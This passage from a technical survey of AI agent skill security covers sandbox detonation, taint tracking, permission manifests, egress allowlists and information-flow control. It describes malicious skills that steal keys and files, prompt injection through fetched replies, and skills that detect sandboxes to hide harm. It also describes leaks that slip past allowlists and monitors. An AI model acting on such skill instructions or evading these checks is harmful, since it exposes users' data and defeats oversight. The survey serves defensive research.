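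If a skill sends out a planted fake key, that is strong evidence of theft, but a skill also sends a key when it logs in to its own service, so someone still has to check where the key went. The containers captured outgoing traffic without forwarding it, which protected outsiders from live malware but also meant that a skill requesting instructions from a server got no reply. The test could record the request but not what the agent would have done with the reply.

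The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* has a similar limit, because it skips unknown remote programs and only logs the blocked command. Giving a language model the sandbox's record along with the skill's text still raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85. Adding static findings raised the score to 0.89, with 12 of 80 malicious skills missed and 5 of 60 benign ones flagged.

### How SkillDetonate follows instructions and data

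Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SkillDetonate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and describe it in *Cloak and Detonate*. The system handles two difficulties that ordinary malware sandboxes do not face.

A skill can arrive with a harmless SKILL.md and write its real instructions only when the agent runs one of its scripts. SkillDetonate watches the skill's folder for new instruction files and passes each one to the agent in the same session, as if it had come with the skill. It would do the same with an update like Moltbook's if the update saved its files in that folder, but the agent would receive only what the site was serving that day.

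The other difficulty is that stolen data can pass through the model's context, where monitoring software cannot follow it. SkillDetonate uses taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows the label to see whether the data reaches a forbidden place:

1. The agent tries to read a private key. SkillDetonate returns a unique marker, such as #data1, in place of the contents.
2. The agent puts the marker into a command. Nothing else contains that marker, so the command must have drawn on the key.
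3. A script compresses or encrypts the data, and the marker is no longer visible. SkillDetonate therefore also tracks processes: if a process reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label.
4. Labelled data heads for a network address that is not on the tester's list of trusted destinations. SkillDetonate reports a leak.

A separate rule covers damage to the machine. It flags a skill that writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

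Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a synthetic benchmark and on real malicious skills, each in three forms: the original, a version with the suspicious text rewritten, and a version whose real contents are packed and unpacked only when the skill runs. The table compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's skill-scanner.

| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco's skill-scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks caught, original | 98.0% | 64.0% |
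| Synthetic attacks caught, rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% |
| Synthetic attacks caught, packed | 95.3% | 24% |
| Real malicious skills caught, original | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Real malicious skills caught, rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% |
| Real malicious skills caught, packed | 90.5% | 9.6% |
| Benign skills flagged, all forms | 2.0% | 11.3% |

On average, SkillDetonate caught 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real skills. Without the step that follows new instructions, it caught only 30% of the packed synthetic attacks. Without taint tracking, it caught almost as many attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file anywhere.

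Cisco's scanner was better on the original real skills, and the researchers had tuned their rewriting to defeat that scanner. SkillDetonate also caught 89.3% of synthetic attacks under a disguise another team had designed, so its results do not depend only on the researchers' disguises.

The 2% false-alarm rate, three alarms on 150 packages (50 benign skills in three forms each), is less certain. Skills like clawcall, which sends an API key to the company that issued it, would set off an alarm unless the tester had listed that company as trusted. About 6% of the listings that Pandey and colleagues sampled had both credentials and network access, so the rate on a real registry could well be higher.

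The 87% figure is based on tests of 622 of the 703 real skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Most of these came from two accounts and were built around a fake prerequisite, so the result is mainly evidence that SkillDetonate catches malware installers. Ji and colleagues also kept only skills whose own files produced the harm, which excludes attacks that depend on what a server sends back later.

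A run takes 153 seconds on average, so testing the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would take one machine about five months, or 100 machines a day and a half. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious and the measured rates held, only about 6.5% of the alerts would be correct, though that is nearly three times skill-vetter's share.

### One session exercises few paths

For most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. Others needed a server that had gone offline or an account that the sandbox lacked. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem when they generated malicious skills and ran them to check that they worked. The expected harm appeared for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code, but only 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions.

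Ordinary use also leaves much of a skill unused. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) broke skills down into individual instructions and checked which ones five combinations of agent and model used on a standard set of tasks. On average, a skill's tasks exercised only 39% to 46% of its instructions.

The gap is wider in Pandey and colleagues' sample of 6,309 listings, where most skills ran only once:

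| Capability | Inferred from the files | Recorded in the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | 31% | 286 listings with outbound requests (4.5%) |
| Running shell commands | about 50% | 518 listings (8.2%) |

The two columns do not measure exactly the same thing. The recorded figures count the agent's tools, while a separate count of processes found network programs running for 632 listings (10%). Even that is only about a third of the number of listings with inferred network access. The skill also may not have caused everything in the record. In a smaller group, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it used a shell every time.

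Reading the files and running the skill also turned up mostly different threats. Of the 336 listings that either method flagged, both flagged only 11. Some skills came with a setup script that would change the agent's permanent configuration, but the agent never ran it because no skill file mentioned it. A user who found the script and ran it by hand would cause the change that the test had missed.

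An attacker can also make the harm depend on conditions that a sandbox rarely meets. Liu and colleagues describe a skill called Stealth Ops that downloaded its harmful part only under conditions such as administrator access, a company server's name or a time outside office hours. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox and to behave differently if it is.

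Sandbox tests work better when they are tailored to the skill. Lan and Xiao give the example of a file organiser that quietly sends certain files away for "review". Their system first reads the skill, plants a file of the type the skill looks for, and then asks the agent to tidy the folder. It also imitates missing services, such as Gmail, and repairs failed runs so that a crash does not count as a clean result. The system caught 88% of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of 50 benign ones. Lan and Xiao caution that a skill can still misbehave on untested inputs or over a longer period.

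### What a test run can catch in a relay

A test run records the request a skill makes and the effect of the reply it gets that day. For the forms of fetch and relay described earlier, the coverage looks like this:

| Form | What the test run can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single fetch | The address, any planted data in the request, and a reply that is already hostile | A reply that changes later |
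| Polling | The instruction to keep checking, and any checks during the test | Every check after the test ends |
| One intermediary | A connection to an unexpected server | What the server's owner does with the queries |
| Unread relay | The agent passing on the reply without reading it | The effect of a later, hostile reply on the recipient |

AIR's design skill would have passed a test run on any day before the swap. Polling makes a harmful skill even harder to catch, because the reply can change at every check. Moltbook's checks were at least 30 minutes apart, while Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds and Ji and colleagues after 15 minutes. A tester could speed up the clock to trigger more checks, but the server would still return only its current replies.

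A server can also recognise a tester, just as it can recognise a scanner that follows links. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes websites that check whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a known security company or data centre. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds that a site's operator could send hostile text only to particular AI agents, so a test with a different agent would miss it.

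The tester could supply a hostile reply instead of waiting for one. When AIR's skill requested the Stitch documentation, the sandbox could return a page with instructions to run a harmless test program. If the agent ran it, the tester would know that whoever controlled the page could control the agent, even though the real page was still safe. This would show that the skill exposed the agent to attack, but not whether the skill's author intended harm, and the result would depend on the model used in the test.

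Outgoing data is easier to catch, provided the tester knows which data matters. SkillDetonate labels files on a configured list, such as private keys and password files, so it could report the upload of a user's spreadsheet only if the spreadsheet were on that list. The tester would also have to decide whether to trust the validation service. If the skill declares the service and the tester trusts it, the upload looks normal even if the service later sells the file.

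The stock-analysis skill that Etteib and colleagues found raises the same question of what to label. It sent no secret files, so taint tracking would probably have detected nothing. But it connected to an unexplained proxy, which a reviewer could have spotted in an ordinary network log on the first run.

### Monitoring every real run

Pandey and colleagues leave open whether monitoring ordinary sessions after installation would catch what a sandbox misses. Such monitoring would at least record the actual reply when it arrives, the user's real files, and the parts of the skill they use. After AIR's swap, a monitor on a user's machine could have recorded the agent downloading and running a new script.

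Tools for such monitoring exist. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a monitor inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that tracks which processes handle which files. The paper assumes that the kernel and the program that loads the monitor are trustworthy, so an agent with administrator rights might be able to disable the monitor.

SkillDetonate's taint tracking would be harder to use in real sessions. A sandbox can replace a key with a marker because the task does not have to succeed, but a skill in a real session needs the real key to log in. With process tracking alone, everything the agent's process wrote after reading one private file would be labeled as tainted, even harmless work. Decrypting traffic to inspect it would also give whoever ran the monitor a copy of the user's private data.

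A monitor that only records would report a theft after the data had left, unless other software blocked the request first. The report could still protect other people if it reached the registry quickly. After AIR's swap, an alert from one of the first agents to fetch the changed page could have led someone to shut down the domain before most of the other agents fetched it.

Some harm would look normal in the log even if the session were fully monitored. For example, a false but plausible exchange rate would appear as an ordinary reply from the expected address. Detecting it would require a second source for the rate.

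## Can permissions and network limits stop data from leaving?

Scanners and test runs can miss a harmful skill, so users also need limits that still apply after installation. If an agent cannot open a file or connect to a server, a skill's instruction to do so fails, whatever its author intended. It is hard to block data theft without also blocking the skill's ordinary work.

### What skills declare now

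To enforce permissions, an agent's software needs an accurate list of what each skill requires. The standard's `allowed-tools` field does not provide one, because it pre-approves tools rather than restricting them, and few authors fill it in. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings, of which only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. They compared those declarations with what the skills' files could do:

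| Declaration | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the files | 166 | 22% |
| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Lists something the files don't use | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 declarations (59%) understated what the skill could do. Authors mostly left out shell commands and network access, which a skill needs to send data away. The field also has no term for credentials or for environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. Authors can mention these needs in a separate free-text field, but software cannot reliably check that text against the skill's files.

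More declarations would not necessarily mean more accurate ones. Skills on ClawHub used the field almost twice as often as those on SkillsMP, but 88% of the ClawHub declarations understated what the skill does, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

Missing declarations also make monitoring harder. Li and colleagues point out that in Mitiga's demonstration the agent only followed the skill's instructions. To recognise the theft, a monitor would have needed a description of the skill's normal file and network use.

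### SkillGuard: checking each tool call

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest that software enforces, modelled on Android app permissions. Each entry names a capability, such as READ_FILE or POST_WEB, and an effect: allow, deny or ask the user to confirm. An entry can also have constraints, such as a limit to files in the current project, and a priority for settling conflicts with other entries. Unlike `allowed-tools`, the manifest's capabilities cover passwords and access keys.

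SkillGuard checks a tool call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before it runs and translates the tool's name into a capability.
2. It looks up the capability in the session's policy, which combines default rules, the manifests of loaded skills and the user's earlier approvals.
3. It applies the matching entry. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can approve the action once, approve it for the session or refuse. A session approval keeps the entry's constraints.
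4. If the call runs a shell command, a small agent inspects the command and any scripts it uses, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks those too, and blocks the command if the inspection fails.

The last step deals with attacks like the backup script in the PowerPoint demonstration. A document skill's manifest may allow it to read files, but a script that uploads them also needs the POST_WEB capability. Pan and colleagues are inconsistent about what SkillGuard does when a manifest lacks a capability. In one passage it asks the user, and in another it blocks the call. In their experiments, it blocked the call.

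They tested 50 cases from SKILL-INJECT, each with a contextual and an obvious injection. Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% / 54.0% | 56.0% / 36.0% | 92.9% / 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% / 6.0% | 48.0% / 14.0% | 97.6% / 78.0% |
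| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% / 2.0% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 70.7% / 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% / 20.7% | 36.7% / 18.0% | 87.1% / 80.6% |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks by about two fifths for contextual injections and by half for obvious ones. Every request for a declared permission was approved in the experiment, so a user who refused some might have stopped more attacks. But two of the researchers wrote the manifests, using the clean versions of the skills. A hostile author could declare POST_WEB, so a registry would need someone else to write or check the manifest.

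Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. In one, an email skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", using the same permissions required to send an ordinary email. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it had permission to edit. Pan and colleagues conclude that network permissions should name the domains or addresses a skill may contact.

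*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) found the same weakness when it ran SkillGuard on Claude Code. Every attempt to send data out succeeded because SkillGuard judged the shell commands by capability, not destination.

### SkillFortify: what the proof covers

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes a tool called SkillFortify, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its model defines a capability as a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is one of eight resources, such as the file system, the network or the shell, and *ℓ* is a level of access:

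NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

A skill may perform an action only if it has declared access to the resource the action needs, at the required level or higher. For example, a skill that declares (network, READ) may fetch a page but not upload a file, which needs (network, WRITE). If one skill calls another, the second can receive no more permissions than the first has.

SkillFortify checks this rule before a skill is installed but does not enforce it while the skill runs. It reads the skill's files and infers what access they need. A web address implies (network, READ), and a shell command implies (shell, WRITE). If everything it infers is within the declared set, the theorem guarantees that no behaviour covered by the analysis exceeds the declaration. Bhardwaj also proves what a correctly built runtime sandbox would guarantee, but leaves building one to future work.

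The guarantee does not cover a skill that builds a command as it runs or fetches harmful code later, so SkillFortify could not have detected AIR's link swap. In its own benchmark of 540 skills, it flagged none of the 270 benign ones but missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones. Bhardwaj says the theorem concerns declared capabilities and does not make SkillFortify a complete malware detector.

The more serious gap is that a skill can do harm while staying within its declared capabilities. A skill that declares (filesystem, READ) and (network, WRITE) can upload any file to any server, because neither pair specifies a file or a destination. Even (network, READ) is enough to leak private data, since a skill can put the data in the address of an ordinary web request.

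Whether an action is excessive also depends on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill that records periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks to see the last seven days, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history. SkillScope treats an action as over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or the task would succeed without it. It confirmed such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%).

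SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that these actions run only when a request needs them. In a test, this removed 89% of the over-privileged actions, and every legitimate task still succeeded. SkillScope covers only behaviour that appears in the files or during testing, so it too would miss a later change in a fetched page.

### Egress allowlists

An egress allowlist lets a program contact only the addresses on the list. It can therefore allow a weather service while blocking a stranger's server, which a general network permission cannot do. Anthropic explains that shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and enforces the list. Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a new domain.

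The list restricts only traffic that must pass through the proxy. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The list does not apply to WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages, which has its own permission rules and a domain safety check. Hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Some of the malicious skills described earlier used them to send data or download code.

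Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually with the user's approval. But if the user has already approved all commands that use a particular download tool, Claude can retry those commands without asking again. A strict mode turns these retries off. If the built-in tools and hooks need the same limits, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

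*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a stricter set-up for testing coding agents. All traffic must go through a proxy that allows only a fixed list of 205 domains, and a firewall rejects anything that tries to bypass it. Before each session, automated probes try to get around the restrictions. A list of that length suits general programming, but a skill that needs only one of those domains could send data to the other 204. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) instead describes a separate list for each task, with a proxy that also rejects requests where a permitted name leads to a different host.

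A separate list for each skill would be narrower still. U.Today reports that the security company CertiK has called for enforced permissions of this kind. But skills in one session share the agent's context and often its network connection, so the software would have to work out which skill prompted each request.

An allowlist with even one domain on it gives an agent access to all of that service. Docker warns that an agent allowed to reach github.com can also reach content that other users have posted there, and could use the site to send data out. Docker adds that someone may be able to route traffic for a blocked site through a permitted one, a technique called domain fronting. A permitted host may also store text or files that others can read, as Darktrace showed in a November 2026 lab test that used stolen credentials and did not involve an agent skill (Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude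 API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*).

The system in *Who Grades the Agent?* closes this route for the model provider's own servers. Its relay forwards requests for the model's output and by default rejects requests to the provider's other services, including file storage. The relay also adds the access key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

### A weather skill and a private file

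Suppose a weather skill is allowed to contact only api.weather.example. The user has opened salaries.csv in the same session, and the agent has an email tool.

| What happens | Effect of the skill's allowlist | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the forecast for Oslo | Passes, as it should | Nothing needed |
| The skill has the agent upload the salaries to another server | Blocked | Nothing needed |
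| The skill has the agent add the salaries to its weather request | Passes | A rule about who may receive the salaries |
| The reply tells the agent to email the salaries to a stranger | Passes if the email tool has its own permission | A rule about who may receive the salaries, or one that stops fetched text from triggering emails |
| The reply tells the agent to delete the file | Passes, because nothing leaves | A rule that stops fetched text from triggering deletions |
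| The agent shows a link with a salary in its address, and the user clicks it | Passes, because the user's browser makes the request | Removing such links from the agent's replies |
| The service returns a false temperature | Passes | A second weather service |

An allowlist would have stopped the stock-analysis skill from using its unexplained proxy, unless the user had approved that address. It would not have protected Moltbook's users from changed instructions, because the skill needs moltbook.com to work. It would also have allowed AIR's page if the user had approved its domain for documentation.

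### Rules about the data

To stop the salaries from going to the weather service, the software has to check what a request contains as well as where it is going. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and reading the labels before each action. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which track how sensitive the data is, from integrity labels, which track how trustworthy it is.

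One way to write a confidentiality label is as a set of permitted readers. Let *R*(*d*) be the readers of data *d*. The agent may send *d* to host *h* only if *h* ∈ *R*(*d*), and when it combines two pieces of data, only readers of both may receive the result:

*R*(*d*₁ + *d*₂) = *R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂)

In the example, *R*(Oslo) = {user, weather service} and *R*(salaries) = {user}. The software blocks a request that contains both, because its label is {user}, and allows one that contains only Oslo.

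The taint tracking that Ji and colleagues use in test runs is less strict, and would allow the salaries to be sent to the weather service if the tester had listed that service as trusted.

Labels are hard to maintain once a language model has read the data. Anything the model writes afterwards could draw on the salary file, so a cautious system has to label all of it {user} and then block even the harmless request for Oslo. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels become useless.

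FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces the problem by storing some data in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. If the salaries stayed in a variable, the model could still ask for the weather in Oslo.

A small leak remains possible. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover cases where private data affects which action the agent takes. An agent might request the weather for Oslo if a salary is above some figure and for Bergen if it is below. Neither request contains the salary, but the weather service could learn something about it from the choice of city.

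### Keeping fetched text from triggering actions

Integrity labels limit what the agent can do after reading the weather service's reply. FIDES gives the model's context a low integrity label once it contains text from an untrusted source, and the agent then cannot take consequential actions such as emailing an outside address. This restriction applies whether or not the model would have followed the instruction in the reply.

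*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out two rules. A consequential action requires a trusted context. A tool that sends data out requires either a trusted context or recipients who are permitted to read the data.

The second rule doesn't stop the upload if the attacker wrote the skill and the software treats installed skills as trusted. An instruction in SKILL.md to upload the salaries then runs in a trusted context, so the rule allows it. A system for third-party skills would have to label the skill's text as untrusted or check the recipients every time. Checking recipients seems more practical, because labelling every skill as untrusted would block the consequential actions people install skills to perform.

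Another approach is to have a separate model read the untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Willison's version, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. For the weather skill, this could work as follows:

1. The planning model requests the forecast, and the software stores the reply in a variable.
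2. The quarantined model reads the reply and extracts the temperature.
3. Ordinary code checks that the result is a single number between −60 and 60.
4. The planning model receives the number.

Step 3 blocks an instruction to delete the salary file but can let a false temperature through. The pattern works less well when the agent needs the text itself. Moltbook's skill has the agent read other members' posts and reply to them, so a rule against acting after reading untrusted text would block every reply.

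Information-flow systems therefore allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement, which lets software treat selected outside text as trusted for a defined purpose. Someone has to choose these exceptions well, because a user who endorsed everything from moltbook.com would again be relying on whoever could edit its files.

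### Checking each transfer against the task

Gao and colleagues avoid labelling everything the model reads. Their system checks each outgoing request against a short set of rules for the current task. For a request *e* they require:

- *r*(*e*) = *s*: the recipient is the one the task names.
- *c*(*x*(*e*)) = true: the content passes a check for what the task should send.
- *n*(*ρ*) + *n*(*e*) ≤ *L*: the amount already sent plus this request stays within the task's limit.

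For the weather skill, *s* would be the weather service, *c* could accept only a city from a fixed list, and *L* could be one request. These limits would keep the salaries out of the request, though the choice of city could still leak a little information.

The task's owner first sets the recipient, the content check and the limit. Before the skill runs, a language model proposes the detailed rules, which ordinary code then enforces. A hostile skill might influence the proposal, but the rules can only narrow what the owner has permitted.

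The researchers tested this on four combinations of agent and model. The agent often did not attempt the harmful transfer, so the table gives success rates both for attempted attacks and for all sessions with a malicious skill.

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | All malicious sessions in which data got through | Benign sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
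| Fixed allowlist | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Rules for each task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 75% figure is a worst case for allowlists, because the permitted list deliberately included destinations that the attacks often used. The test still shows how little an allowlist helps when an attacker can read what arrives at a permitted address.

The perfect result for the per-task rules also depended on the set-up. The software held back anything it could not read. The legitimate tasks sent unencrypted files, which it could inspect, while the attacks used encryption. Most real services use encryption, so a practical version would have to decrypt the traffic or inspect the data before it is encrypted. The researchers also specified the right recipient, content and amount for each task, which a user asking about the weather would not normally do.

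### Asking the user

When the software cannot determine whether an action is safe, it can prompt the user for approval. But people may approve these prompts out of habit, just as they get used to the warnings Pandey and colleagues discuss. Mitiga's skill succeeded despite four user interactions.

Permission prompts are also less useful when they don't show what data is being sent. If Claude Code asks whether a command may connect to api.weather.example, the user can reasonably agree, because the prompt doesn't show that the request contains the salaries. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) suggests asking the user when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill with network access. These prompts would appear less often and show the user the risk, but the software would first have to track data well enough to detect the transfer.

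Anthropic offers its sandbox partly to reduce approval prompts. In one mode, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without approval because the operating system limits what they can reach. This replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones about which files and domains to permit. A mistake in those settings is more serious because nobody reviews the individual commands.

Tight settings can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Codex completed 78.0% of its tasks with SkillGuard, compared with 97.6% without it, and Pan and colleagues suggest that incomplete manifests may have blocked legitimate steps. A weather skill can work with one address, but a research skill that follows links cannot list its destinations in advance. Its user could run it in a separate session without private files, leaving little for an attacker to steal through a hostile page. That would not work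 for a skill that has to compare the user's own documents with web content.
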